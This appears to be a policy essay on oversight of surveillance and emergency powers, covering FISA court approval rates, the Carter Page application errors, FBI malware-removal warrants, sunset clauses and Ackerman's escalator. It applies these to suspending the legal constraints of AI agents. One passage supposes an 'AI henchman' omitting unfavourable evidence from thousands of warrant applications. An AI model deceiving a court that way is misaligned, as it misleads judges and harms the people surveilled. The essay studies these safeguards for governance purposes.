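Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti reported that the American surveillance court received 199 applications and issued 207 orders in 1979, with no changes or refusals. Attorney General Janet Reno reported 886 applications for 1999, also with no changes or refusals. The court turned down four applications in 2003, according to Justice Department figures quoted by Talking Points Memo, but approved one of them later the same day after the government amended it. It also made substantive changes in 79 of that year's 1,727 cases. IVN's *FISA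 Court Rejected Zero Surveillance Requests from NSA, FBI in 2015* quotes a tally of 38,365 approvals and about a dozen rejections between 1979 and 2015.

Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Walton replied that these totals covered only final applications, after the government had changed or abandoned drafts a judge disliked. The court then began counting the changes it prompted, and found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters between July and September 2013. Walton admitted that it was often a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor quoted by CIO, considered the figure nearly useless unless people knew what the court had objected to, and doubted that the court was pushing back as hard as it should.

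The courts now publish their own count, which includes drafts that the government dropped after learning that a judge would refuse them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts for 2025. By the department's method, the court approved all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance and modified eight of the proposed orders. By the courts' method, judges received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches. They granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, partly denied 15 and refused three, so they altered or refused 39% of what they received.

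The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported no complete refusals for 2024, and its table shows modifications or partial denials in about 26% of comparable applications. The office defines a modification as a substantive change to the proposed order, such as a shorter period, a different target description or a new duty to report back. It does not count cases in which the government added facts to its application at the court's request, so the figures omit some of the judges' influence.

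The secret court is not unusually lenient by these measures. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that American judges received 553 applications for law-enforcement wiretaps in 1979 and refused none. Walton found that they authorised all but five of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012.

British commissioners also refuse few applications. IPCO recorded 13 refusals in 2024 across all the powers that commissioners review. Commissioners refused eight of 3,036 applications for targeted equipment interference and one of 3,059 for interception. They asked for more information in another 93 cases, and most of those applicants got approval after supplying it or revising the request.

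Low refusal rates could mean either that judges defer to the executive or that officials bring only their strongest cases. The high rate of modification in the American court suggests that its judges do not sign whatever they receive. It does not show how often they wrongly approve an application, because the statistics count mistaken and correct approvals alike. Finding the mistakes requires comparing the applications with the evidence behind them.

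### The Carter Page applications

The Justice Department's inspector general made that comparison in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI obtained four successive surveillance orders against Page, each approved by a different judge. In December 2019 the inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

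The FBI had not told the court that Page had a past relationship with another US agency and had given it information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for that agency, and later pleaded guilty to doing so. The FBI also interviewed the main source behind the allegations it relied on, learned things that cast doubt on them, and left what it learned out of the later applications. The Justice Department eventually conceded that at least the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis.

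Renewal failed as a safeguard here. The time limit forced the FBI to return to the court three times, but each time the FBI gave the same uncorrected account and left out more information.

The inspector general then audited a sample of 29 other applications, approved over about five years, to see whether the Page case was unusual. FBI rules required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim. The FBI could not find the files for four applications, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 others. In the final audit in 2021, the inspector general counted more than 400 failures to follow the rules in those 29 cases and found that files were missing or incomplete for about 180 of more than 7,000 applications.

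A statement can be true even if the document supporting it is missing. The Justice Department concluded that only a handful of the errors in the sample were material and that none invalidated an order. The audit therefore suggests that the Page applications were unusually bad, but that the FBI's system for preventing such failures was weak everywhere the auditors looked. Judges had relied on that system and could not see that it was failing.

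In Britain, officials also gave false evidence to the High Court and the surveillance tribunal in a case about an MI5 informant. In September 2025 the prime minister directed the commissioner to investigate how this happened, IPCO announced.

An AI agent that drafts warrant applications could attach the source document to every sentence and flag evidence that points the other way. A law-following agent should also refuse to help mislead the court. An AI henchman could instead omit whatever hurt the government's case from thousands of applications, with no uneasy colleague to object. Law-following design therefore matters most for the agents that write the applications, and any suspension order should preserve their duty of honesty to the court.

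### Warrants to clean private computers

The FBI has already used warrants to carry out operations much like the router example. In early 2021, hackers broke into computers around the world through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds of American machines still had them weeks later. In April a federal judge in Texas authorised the FBI to enter those machines, copy the web shells and delete them. The Justice Department said the FBI had not fixed the flaws or looked for other malware.

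Later operations went further. In 2022 the FBI removed Russian military malware from firewall devices that controlled a larger network of infected machines, and closed the access route the hackers had been using. Around the start of 2024 it removed malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had been using to hide attacks on American infrastructure, and from a separate router network run by Russian military intelligence. In an operation that ended in January 2025, it deleted Chinese malware from about 4,200 American computers under nine warrants.

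A rule change in 2016 made these operations easier to authorise. Before then, federal judges could normally issue warrants only for property in their own districts. Under the amended rule, one judge can approve remote searches of hacked computers spread over five or more districts. The government must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, but it can do so after the search.

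These cases weaken the argument that an agency needs to suspend an agent's constraints to deal with infected routers, since a judge can make the entry lawful. The nine successive warrants also show that short time limits can work across a long operation, because the FBI had to keep returning to the court and eventually stopped.

Still, a search warrant is an imperfect legal fit for this work. The rule lets judges authorise officers to search computers and to seize or copy information. Deleting a web shell after copying it can be treated as a seizure, but changing a router's settings to keep hackers out looks more like a repair, which the rule does not mention. The owners were not in court to raise this objection or to ask who would pay if the FBI's commands damaged their equipment. If governments want AI agents to do this kind of work routinely, a legislature should decide whether a search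 warrant is the right authority for it.

### One-sided hearings at machine speed

Most warrant hearings are one-sided because telling the target would defeat the purpose. In the United States, the surveillance court can partly make up for this by appointing an outside advocate, called an amicus curiae. It must normally do so when an application raises a new or significant question of law. Since 2024, it has also normally had to appoint one when reviewing the procedures for Section 702, a programme that targets foreigners abroad. The courts reported seven amicus appointments in 2024, compared with 352 applications.

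Invented numbers can illustrate why an advocate to oppose the government might be worth having. Suppose officials submit 1,000 applications in a year and 50 are improper. A judge who hears only the government catches 40% of the improper ones, or 20, and approves the other 30. If an opposing advocate raises the catch rate to 70%, the judge catches 35 and approves 15.

Now suppose AI agents submit 100,000 applications and the same share are improper. A judge who hears only one side approves 3,000 of the 5,000 improper applications. With an advocate in every case, the judge would still approve 1,500. The safeguard is as accurate as before, but its mistakes harm a hundred times as many people.

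Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that judges would keep the same catch rate under the load. At fifteen minutes each, 100,000 applications would take 25,000 hours, roughly a year's work for fourteen judges. The advocate's benefit is also uncertain. An advocate in the Page case could have challenged the FBI's reasoning, but would have needed the FBI's files to discover what it had left out. To raise the catch rate, an advocate would need access to the evidence as well as a right to speak.

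Britain's system for communications data gives some idea of how approval works at high volume. Staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), who are not judges, decided 320,539 requests for this data in 2024, or about 880 a day. They authorised 291,345, rejected 65 and returned 29,129 for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the request was necessary. So reviewers can scrutinise requests on a large scale, at least when the requests are fairly standard.

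But the volume rose by 9% that year, and the government cut IPCO's budget for the following year by about 4%. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean slower decisions or fewer and shallower inspections. It was also exploring AI tools for its own work, but promised that humans would keep making the decisions. If agencies use AI to write requests, the approving body will fall behind unless it also uses AI to check them, but then both sides may rely on similar models and miss the same errors.

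### Approving many acts at once

To avoid a flood of applications, a judge can approve many acts in one order. The malware warrants covered a large group of machines with the same infection. The judge could assess the group fairly because the important facts were the same for each machine. British law has similar "thematic" warrants, which cover several people or devices connected to one investigation. In 2019 the commissioners refused a number of thematic applications from law enforcement agencies for equipment interference.

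Section 702, which Congress created in 2008 with an expiry date, goes much further. As Walton explained, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify a programme of surveillance to the court. A judge reviews the rules for choosing targets and for handling Americans' information, normally within thirty days. If the rules are deficient, the government must correct them within another thirty days or stop. Intelligence officers later choose individual targets under the rules, without the judge's approval. The court modified all three of the certifications it decided in 2024, so its review has some force, but the judge cannot use it to catch an officer who misapplies a sound rule.

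With AI agents, it matters a great deal whether a judge approves a list or a rule for making the list. An order covering 4,000 identified routers leaves the agents almost no choice of target, while one covering every router they consider a threat gives them much the same discretion that Halifax gave his men. A judge who approves a batch should be able to tell from the order alone whether it covers a particular router.

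Batches do have one advantage for the judge. If a single AI system prepares every application, it will tend to repeat its mistakes, so checking a sample can reveal them. If 5% of a very large batch is improper, a random sample of 100 applications has a better than 99% chance of including at least one bad case. The judge could then reject the batch until the agency explained what had gone wrong. As with the advocate, this works only if the person checking the sample can see the underlying evidence.

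### Panels of judges

O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of panels of judges to settle disputes about what the law requires of AI agents. Drawing the judges at random would make it hard for a government to steer a case towards friendly judges. By contrast, the chief justice of the United States selects all the members of the surveillance court.

A panel suits a disputed question of law. In the router case, it might decide whether "seizing" malware includes changing a router's settings. Both sides could argue the point in general terms without revealing a secret operation, and every law-following agent could then apply the answer. Leaving the question to a panel would also stop the executive from making an act lawful by declaring it so.

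Adding judges would help less when an application is missing facts. If a judge who hears only one side catches 40% of improper applications, a majority of three such judges deciding independently catches only about 35%, because each is more likely to be wrong than right about a bad application. If an opposing advocate raises each judge's catch rate to 70%, a majority of three catches about 78%. Real judges reading the same misleading file would not make independent mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. A government with money for either two more judges or a well-informed opponent should pay for the opponent first.

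A panel that takes months to hear argument would also be too slow to rule on an emergency order, although it could settle foreseeable questions in advance and leave a single duty judge to apply the answers. Its rulings would need a route of appeal, because a panel's misreading of the computer-access law would have wider effects than a single judge's. It would affect every agent built to follow the panel's rulings, not just the case in hand.

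## Automatic expiry

A sunset clause limits how long a legal power, or an order made under it, can last without renewal. A judge who refuses a warrant blocks only that request, and the statute authorizing such warrants stays in force.

### Reversing the default

Ordinary laws continue until somebody repeals them. In the United States, repeal takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. A president who wants to keep a power can therefore block repeal with just over a third of either chamber. Under a sunset clause, people who want the power to continue must pass a new law, so a majority in either chamber can end the power by refusing to renew it.

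In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 198 against a short extension of Section 702, the programme for surveillance of foreigners abroad, as IBTimes UK reports in *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The authority lapsed the next day, although those 218 members could not have repealed the law on their own.

The English Parliament used the same method against the Crown in 1689. The Bill of Rights barred the king from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Act, which allowed courts martial to punish deserters, expired after a few months, so a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep calling Parliament. Antonios Kouroutakis tells the longer history in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) and defends the clauses as a way for legislatures to keep control of powers they delegate.

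### What a second vote is for

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, set out the general case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators facing a new danger know little about it, and usually less than the executive does. A temporary law lets them act on poor information and decide again once they have seen the results. It also gives the executive a reason to share what it knows, since it needs their votes to renew the law. The drawbacks are that the legislature has to deliberate again and lobbyists get another chance to influence the law.

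John Finn (2010) doubted that sunset clauses in antiterrorism laws produced much deliberation. They may even make harsh laws easier to pass, because a hesitant legislator can vote yes and promise to look again later. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened American surveillance powers, passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, with end dates on many of its surveillance sections. John Ip (2013) considered sunset clauses a more useful, if imperfect, prompt for review. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás argued that their value depends on evaluation before the end date. The title of *Snoozing Democracy* (2016), which she later wrote with Kouroutakis, refers to the worry that legislators will keep extending emergency laws.

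Section 702 offers evidence for both camps. Congress has changed the programme mainly when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025) in *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In the renewal that took effect in 2018, Congress restricted "abouts" collection, in which the government gathers messages that merely mention a target, and in 2024 it banned it. But the 2024 renewal also let the government use the programme to investigate the international drug trade, and demand help from almost any service provider with access to communications equipment. Elizabeth Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that this vastly expanded the programme's potential reach.

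The 2024 renewal also wrote into law the FBI's internal rules on who must approve a search for Americans' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal cannot explain the whole drop, because the FBI already had the rules. Goitein adds that the FBI did not track every search, so the true number may be much higher.

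Gersen's argument also depends on legislators having the facts before they vote. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law required. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary. In late October two senators complained that it had published neither, and suggested that the administration hoped to win renewal first. If a cyber agency could withhold a ruling against its AI agents until after the renewal vote, legislators would learn very little from the vote.

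### Who may renew

An end date does little to restrain officials who can extend it themselves. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to collect communications without the court orders that the surveillance statute normally required. Each authorisation lasted about 45 days. Before it expired, intelligence officials wrote a new assessment of the terrorist threat, which some of them called the "scary memo". The attorney general then certified that the programme was lawful, and the president renewed the authorisation. Five agencies' inspectors general described this routine in a joint report in 2009.

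The programme ran on the president's authority from October 2001 until early 2007, long enough for about 43 periods of 45 days. Congress did not vote on any of them, and few of its members knew about the programme until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

The routine broke down once, in March 2004, when Justice Department lawyers concluded that they could not defend part of the programme. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal in his place. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside on 10 March, but he would not overrule Comey. The next day President Bush renewed the programme with his own counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials prepared to resign. Bush then agreed to changes, and within days he ended the bulk collection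 of internet metadata, the records of who contacted whom online. The collection resumed that July under an order from the surveillance court.

The short authorisation period helped because the White House had to answer the lawyers' objection by 11 March. Under an open-ended authorisation, it could have let the argument drag on. But the president went ahead without the signature, and only the prospect of mass resignations changed his mind. If AI agents wrote the threat assessment and checked the programme's legality, a law-following agent could refuse to certify an unlawful programme. But it could not embarrass the president by resigning, and an official could still sign instead, as the president's counsel did.

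Renewal went differently when the government had to ask an outside body for it. In January 2007, the Congressional Research Service explains, the surveillance court let the government decide whether there was probable cause to link someone on a call to Al Qaeda or an affiliated group. When the government first sought renewal in May, the court took over that decision and required approval for each target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap" and had to argue for wider power in Congress, which in August voted publicly to pass the Protect America Act, a temporary law allowing broader surveillance for 180 days.

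Self-renewal can also happen openly, as when American presidents extend their own declared emergencies each year under the National Emergencies Act.

### Whether the power or the order expires

The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, and Congress created Section 702 that July. By the spring of 2026 it had renewed the section five times, counting short extensions. In April it extended the section by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and then by about six weeks. The law's own terms repealed the section and the rest of the title containing it on 12 June.

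Collection went on as before. In March the surveillance court had reportedly approved the programme for another year, and a transition clause keeps every "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own end date (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*). The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), 278 days after the power expired. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The law was still lapsed in early December.

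Officials can plan for this gap. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), a law firm's article on Mondaq, explains that the government has in the past renewed its directives to communications companies shortly before the statute was due to expire, reasoning that an order valid when issued lasts for its full term. If a power to suspend AI agents' constraints ended on 31 December and each order could last a year, officials would have an incentive to sign a new order on 30 December.

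There are good reasons to let some orders continue after the law behind them expires, because a sudden stop can damage work in progress and private companies that help the government need to know their legal position. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports that communications carriers warned before the lapse that they could not be expected to bear the legal risk once the law had expired. *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (Shutt) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley predicted "high-stakes litigation" over whether the old certifications would remain valid. The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition clause preserves both the companies' protection from lawsuits and the court's power to compel them. After the Protect America Act expired, the court held that similar wording kept old directives in force.

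The simplest way to shorten the gap is to limit how long each order lasts. If every suspension order lasted at most fourteen days, none could remain in force more than fourteen days after the power expired. The legislature could also provide that every order ends when the statute expires.

Drafters need to check what else will expire along with the power. The repealed title also contained sections that required a court's approval before agencies could target Americans abroad, so that protection ended when the title expired. In a law on suspending AI agents' constraints, the duties to keep logs and answer to inspectors should remain in force after the power to suspend expires.

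Sunset clauses should also say what replaces the expired power. Once the remaining orders expire, American agencies will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target whose communications they collect inside the United States. But in June two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an order would bring back surveillance on the president's authority alone, which Congress spent much of 2007 and 2008 replacing. A sunset clause for AI agents should therefore state that ordinary law is the only authority left after expiry.

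### Renewals attached to other bills

A renewal vote is a poor test of support for a power if voting no also means losing something else. In late 2023, Congress extended Section 702 to April 2024 through the annual defence bill, as the Congressional Research Service records in *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). It had already extended expiring PATRIOT Act powers through a defence spending law in 2009 and a stopgap government funding law in 2019. Legislators who opposed surveillance could vote against it only by voting against the whole bill, including soldiers' pay.

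The argument returned after the November 2026 elections. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports the programme, said that attaching renewal to a larger bill was the only way to pass it that year. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted renewal before a new Congress could make it "a very different 702". Privacy groups opposed using the defence bill, and Demand Progress's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) argues that Democrats and pro-privacy Republicans would have more leverage to add protections in the new Congress. An expiry date is meant to make legislators reconsider a power, but the power's supporters can choose which legislators do so by timing the vote.

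Attaching a renewal to other legislation can also block it. In April House Republicans passed a three-year extension combined with a ban on a government digital currency, which made it "dead on arrival" in the Senate, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). President Trump later said he opposed renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. By December the defence bill was in trouble because Congress was divided over the war with Iran and the size of the military budget, as Jewish Insider reports in *So much to do, so little time* (2026). If negotiators add Section 702 to that bill, renewal of the surveillance power may depend on how Congress views the war.

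A sunset clause could require a separate vote on each renewal. A later legislature can usually override this rule in the same bill that breaks it, but supporters would have to do so openly, which would help the public see what had happened.

### Work already under way

Temporary powers can outlast their original end date, as most of those in the PATRIOT Act did. In October 2001 Congress set sixteen of the Act's surveillance sections to expire on 31 December 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and kept two temporary: one allowing roving wiretaps, which follow a target who switches telephones, and section 215, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records. Congress extended these two provisions nine times, counting stopgaps and one revival after a brief lapse. They expired on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

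Even then, a saving clause let investigators keep using both powers in any intelligence investigation that began before the end date, and for any offence that had begun or occurred by then. The rule makes sense for a case that is a month from completion, but the FBI can keep an investigation of a terrorist organisation open for decades and add new suspects to it. It can therefore use an expired power on people whom nobody suspected when the power expired.

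In the router case, a saving clause for "the investigation of the hostile group" would let the agents enter newly discovered routers indefinitely. A safer clause would cover only the unfinished acts it names. An agent halfway through changing a router's settings could put them in working order, but could not enter the next router. Getting the agent to recognise the deadline and stop safely is partly a technical problem.

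Ending a power to collect records does not delete the records already collected, so what happens to them is a separate question. Under Section 215, for example, the government had collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, a practice Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court held that the section had never authorised this. The section lapsed on 1 June, and a day later Congress revived it in a narrower form that ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. The intelligence director's office then announced that analysts would lose access to the old records on the day bulk collection stopped.

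The deadline mattered because supporters of bulk collection could not keep it just by blocking reform. The leak and the court ruling mattered at least as much, since Congress had extended the same section several times before the public knew how the government was using it.

### How long, and how many renewals

A short expiry period keeps an emergency short only if renewals are hard to pass. Suppose a suspension lasts 60 days and each renewal passes with probability p, regardless of earlier votes. The chance of exactly k renewals is p^k × (1 − p), because k votes must pass and the next must fail. Averaging over k gives an expected p/(1 − p) renewals.

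| Chance that each renewal passes | Expected renewals | Expected time added | Chance of passing the first six renewals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 60 days | 2% |
| 90% | 9 | 540 days | 53% |
| 98% | 49 | 2,940 days, about eight years | 89% |

If suspensions must be renewed every 60 days, they last an average of 3,000 days under a legislature that approves 98% of renewals and 600 days under one that approves 90%, including the first 60 days, even though the first legislature may not look much more compliant. At a 90% approval rate, the expected extension after the first 60 days is 540 days if each renewal lasts 60 days, but nine years if each lasts a year. Shorter periods therefore help, provided that legislators don't start treating frequent votes as a formality.

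Section 702 and the two temporary PATRIOT Act provisions give a rough comparison. Congress extended them sixteen times in all and twice let them lapse without promptly reviving them, a renewal rate of 89%. But the extensions ranged from ten days to nearly six years, and several of the short ones only gave Congress time to finish the same negotiation, so counting each one separately exaggerates how often it reconsidered the powers.

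The formula also assumes that every suspension is equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that half are controversial, with an 82% chance of passing each vote, and half are routine, with a 98% chance. The average at the first vote is still 90%, but the expected number of renewals rises from 9 to about 27 because the routine suspensions last so long. About 86% of the suspensions that survive ten renewals are routine, so the next renewal has roughly a 96% chance of passing. A suspension can therefore look safer from expiry with each renewal, even if no legislator has become less careful.

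Real votes are also linked to one another and to outside events. Agencies build their work around a power and can then say they depend on it. The American government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. Supporters can argue for renewal after a quiet year, as proof that the power works, or after an attack, as proof that the country needs it. A single shock can change many votes at once. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months.

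A shock can also prevent renewal. Himes said that the parties had been "on the cusp" of extending Section 702 in 2026 when Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as acting intelligence director. Democrats withdrew their support because of who would run the programme, and the renewal failed.

A time limit alone can allow an AI agent to do too much. An agent that entered 500 routers an hour could enter 168,000 in fourteen days, far more than a human team could reach. A suspension order could instead expire on a fixed date or after a fixed number of entries, whichever came first.

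### Temporary laws that became permanent

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days later. It let ministers ban organisations and exclude suspects from Great Britain. It also let the police hold people without charge for two days, and for up to five more with the home secretary's approval. The powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

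Parliament renewed the powers in the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, then replaced the Act with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Members usually had to accept or reject a renewal order as a whole, often after a short debate. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law for the government, recommended dropping the word "temporary" from its title because it no longer sounded convincing. The last version remained in force until February 2001, 26 years after the first Act was passed, when the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it.

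Expiry still did some good. In 1998 the government left the power to exclude suspects out of the renewal order, so that power lapsed while the others continued. Legislators could likewise vote separately on each part of a suspension, so that any part could lapse on its own. They might renew an agent's permission to delete malware but let its permission to change router settings end.

France's 2015 state of emergency lasted less than two years but left a permanent law. The government declared it under a 1955 statute after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris that November. The government could maintain it by decree for only twelve days, after which parliament had to vote. The National Assembly approved the first extension, for three months, by 551 votes to 6, and parliament extended the emergency five more times. Officials could search homes and confine people to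 a fixed area without a judge's prior approval. They carried out more than 4,000 searches and used the powers against environmental activists before the Paris climate conference.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new antiterrorism law brought versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, search homes, close places of worship and set up security zones. Parliament set these powers to expire too, at the end of 2020. It later postponed the date, then made the powers permanent in July 2021.

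The permanent versions were narrower. A judge now had to approve home searches in advance, and restrictions on a suspect's movements had to leave room for work and family life. France had exchanged strong temporary powers for weaker permanent ones, so any assessment of the sunset has to consider both the end of the emergency and the later law. With AI agents, the likely equivalent is a suspension order that expires after the legislature has made the same act lawful, in which case a law-following agent would correctly carry on under the new law.

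### Powers that did end

Some temporary powers end without replacement. In 2006 Britain raised the time police could hold terrorism suspects before charging them from 14 days to 28, but the longer limit would expire unless it was regularly renewed. In January 2011 a new government let the longer limit lapse, and the maximum returned to 14 days. Police had not held anyone beyond 14 days since 2007.

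Canada's 2001 antiterrorism law allowed judges to compel testimony in terrorism investigations and allowed police to make preventive arrests. Both powers were due to expire after five years. In February 2007 the House of Commons rejected an extension by 159 votes to 124, and the powers lapsed. Many members of the party that had introduced them voted against the extension. Parliament restored similar powers in 2013, six years after they lapsed.

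Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial ended more because of a court ruling than because of its sunset clause. Parliament passed it in 2001 and renewed it twice. In December 2004 the country's highest court declared it incompatible with human rights law, and Parliament repealed it the following March, before its final end date. Ministers replaced it with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and applied to British citizens as well.

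Officials had hardly used the British detention limit or the two Canadian powers before they lapsed, so losing them made little difference. AI agents could make such little-used powers less common. Because they are cheap to run, an agency could use its suspension power every day and, at each renewal, show legislators a long list of cleaned routers and warn them what would happen if the work stopped. Legislators would need someone outside the agency to tell them how much of that work a warrant could have authorised.

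## Renewal by growing supermajorities

Under an ordinary sunset clause, the tenth renewal of a power needs no more votes than the first, although by then most legislators may have stopped thinking about it. A supermajority escalator requires a larger majority for each renewal. Bruce Ackerman developed the best-known version after the September 11, 2001 attacks. He expected terrorists to strike again every few years and feared that each attack would leave more repressive laws permanently in place.

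### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, argues that an attack on that scale does not endanger the survival of an established democracy. It causes panic, and it catches the security services by surprise. The government therefore needs a short period of extra power, mainly to detain suspects on weaker evidence than criminal law normally requires, so that it can disrupt a second attack and reassure the public. He would limit the power with five rules:

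1. An emergency can begin only after an actual attack that kills many people and threatens more. A warning is not enough, because security agencies can always produce one and will want to keep the evidence secret.
2. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not.
3. A simple majority of the legislature can then extend the emergency for two or three months.
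4. The next two months require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.
5. Once an emergency ends, the share needed to declare a new one falls back in the same steps. A government that has just lost an 80% vote must wait two months before 70% is enough.

Without the last rule, a government could let an emergency lapse and declare a fresh one by simple majority the next day.

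Ackerman raised the threshold for several reasons. Six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does, so it should need broader consent. Modern legislatures are too divided to deliver 80% indefinitely unless terrorists keep succeeding, so everyone can see that the emergency will end. This gives prosecutors a reason to prepare proper cases, and a president who will soon need opposition votes a reason to use the powers mildly. Doubtful legislators can also support the first extension, when a protest vote would change nothing, and later justify refusing another by saying that they have already backed the president twice.

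Ackerman recognised that the escalator also gives the executive a new reason to hide its mistakes, because a president who needs four votes in five cannot rely on party loyalty to survive a scandal. Opposition parties would therefore hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the majority would choose each chair from three opposition names. The committees would see every document immediately, decide how much to share, and report to their colleagues before each vote, in secret session if necessary. If one party controls Congress and another the presidency, these seats would go to the party that does not hold the presidency.

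Innocent detainees would receive compensation from the security services' own budget. In 1988 Congress paid surviving Japanese American internees $20,000 each, which Ackerman calculated as $3.36 per day of a two-year confinement, in 1945 dollars. He wanted much more generous payments, partly as a matter of justice and partly to make officials release people they had detained by mistake.

That rule would suit AI agents well because they are so cheap to run. If an agency had to pay for every router its agents damaged, continuing would cost it money again. The agency would also have to find the owners and tell them what had happened.

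### Counting the days

Suppose that the executive acts alone for 14 days and that each extension lasts 60 days.

| Day of the vote | Share needed | Emergency then runs until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | More than 50% | Day 74 |
| 74 | 60% | Day 134 |
| 134 | 70% | Day 194 |
| 194, then every 60 days | 80% | 60 days after the vote |

A government with steady support from 62% of legislators wins the first two votes and loses the third, so its emergency ends on day 134. With 72% support, the emergency lasts until day 194, and with 85%, the government can renew it indefinitely.

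Support usually falls as an emergency goes on, and in that case the escalator shortens the emergency more. Suppose 95% of legislators vote for the first extension and the government loses eight percentage points before each later vote. By day 194 it has 71% and needs 80%, so the emergency ends. If every renewal needed only a simple majority, the emergency would last almost twice as long, until day 374, when support would have dropped to 47%.

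These results depend on enough legislators being willing to vote no. In the US House of Representatives, 88 of the 435 members could block a renewal that needs 80% support. Ackerman pointed out that 115 members of the House elected in 2000 had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, on 80% of fifteen civil liberties issues. That number is encouraging, but it is only a loose guide to how those members would vote a few months after a massacre.

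The table also shows that no vote takes place during the first 14 days. This weakness matters more for AI agents than for detention. Detention does more harm the longer it lasts, so a rule that shortens it prevents much of the harm, but an agent might finish its work in a weekend, before the legislature has met. Like an urgent-use clause, the escalator would need a cap on what agents may do before the first vote.

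### The exchange with Ackerman's critics

Two replies appeared in the same journal. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, wrote one with Patrick Gudridge of the University of Miami. David Cole, a law professor and civil liberties lawyer, wrote the other.

Cole's basic objection was that it is morally wrong to lock people up on thin suspicion to reassure a frightened public. He cited the Palmer Raids against suspected radicals after the First World War, the internment of Japanese Americans, and the arrests after September 11. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman answered with an imaginary quarantine. A lethal virus escapes from a government laboratory, and no test can detect it for sixty days. Each neighbour is very unlikely to carry it, but Ackerman expected many people to accept confining them all if the authorities treated them decently and paid them. He argued that detaining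 people on a terrorism watch list was morally the same if it greatly reduced the risk of a second attack.

Most of the disagreement is about that "if". Ackerman mentioned one bomber who had planned follow-up attacks, and research on the Mafia suggesting that losing a few key members can wreck a conspiracy, but he gave no example of a mass detention that had stopped an attack. The quarantine also ends with a test that shows who was infected, whereas a suspect may never be able to prove his innocence.

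Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that reassurance was the right goal, because people sometimes have good reason to be alarmed and calming them relieves the pressure on the government to deal with the cause. Ackerman replied that after a huge attack nobody knows what will happen next, so there is no "optimal" level of alarm to preserve, and demagogues will exploit the fear. His critics thought this too fatalistic, since American officials had been assessing the threat from al Qaeda well before 2001. The worry about relieving pressure closely fits the router operation, because manufacturers may feel less pressure to sell secure routers if agents keep removing the malware.

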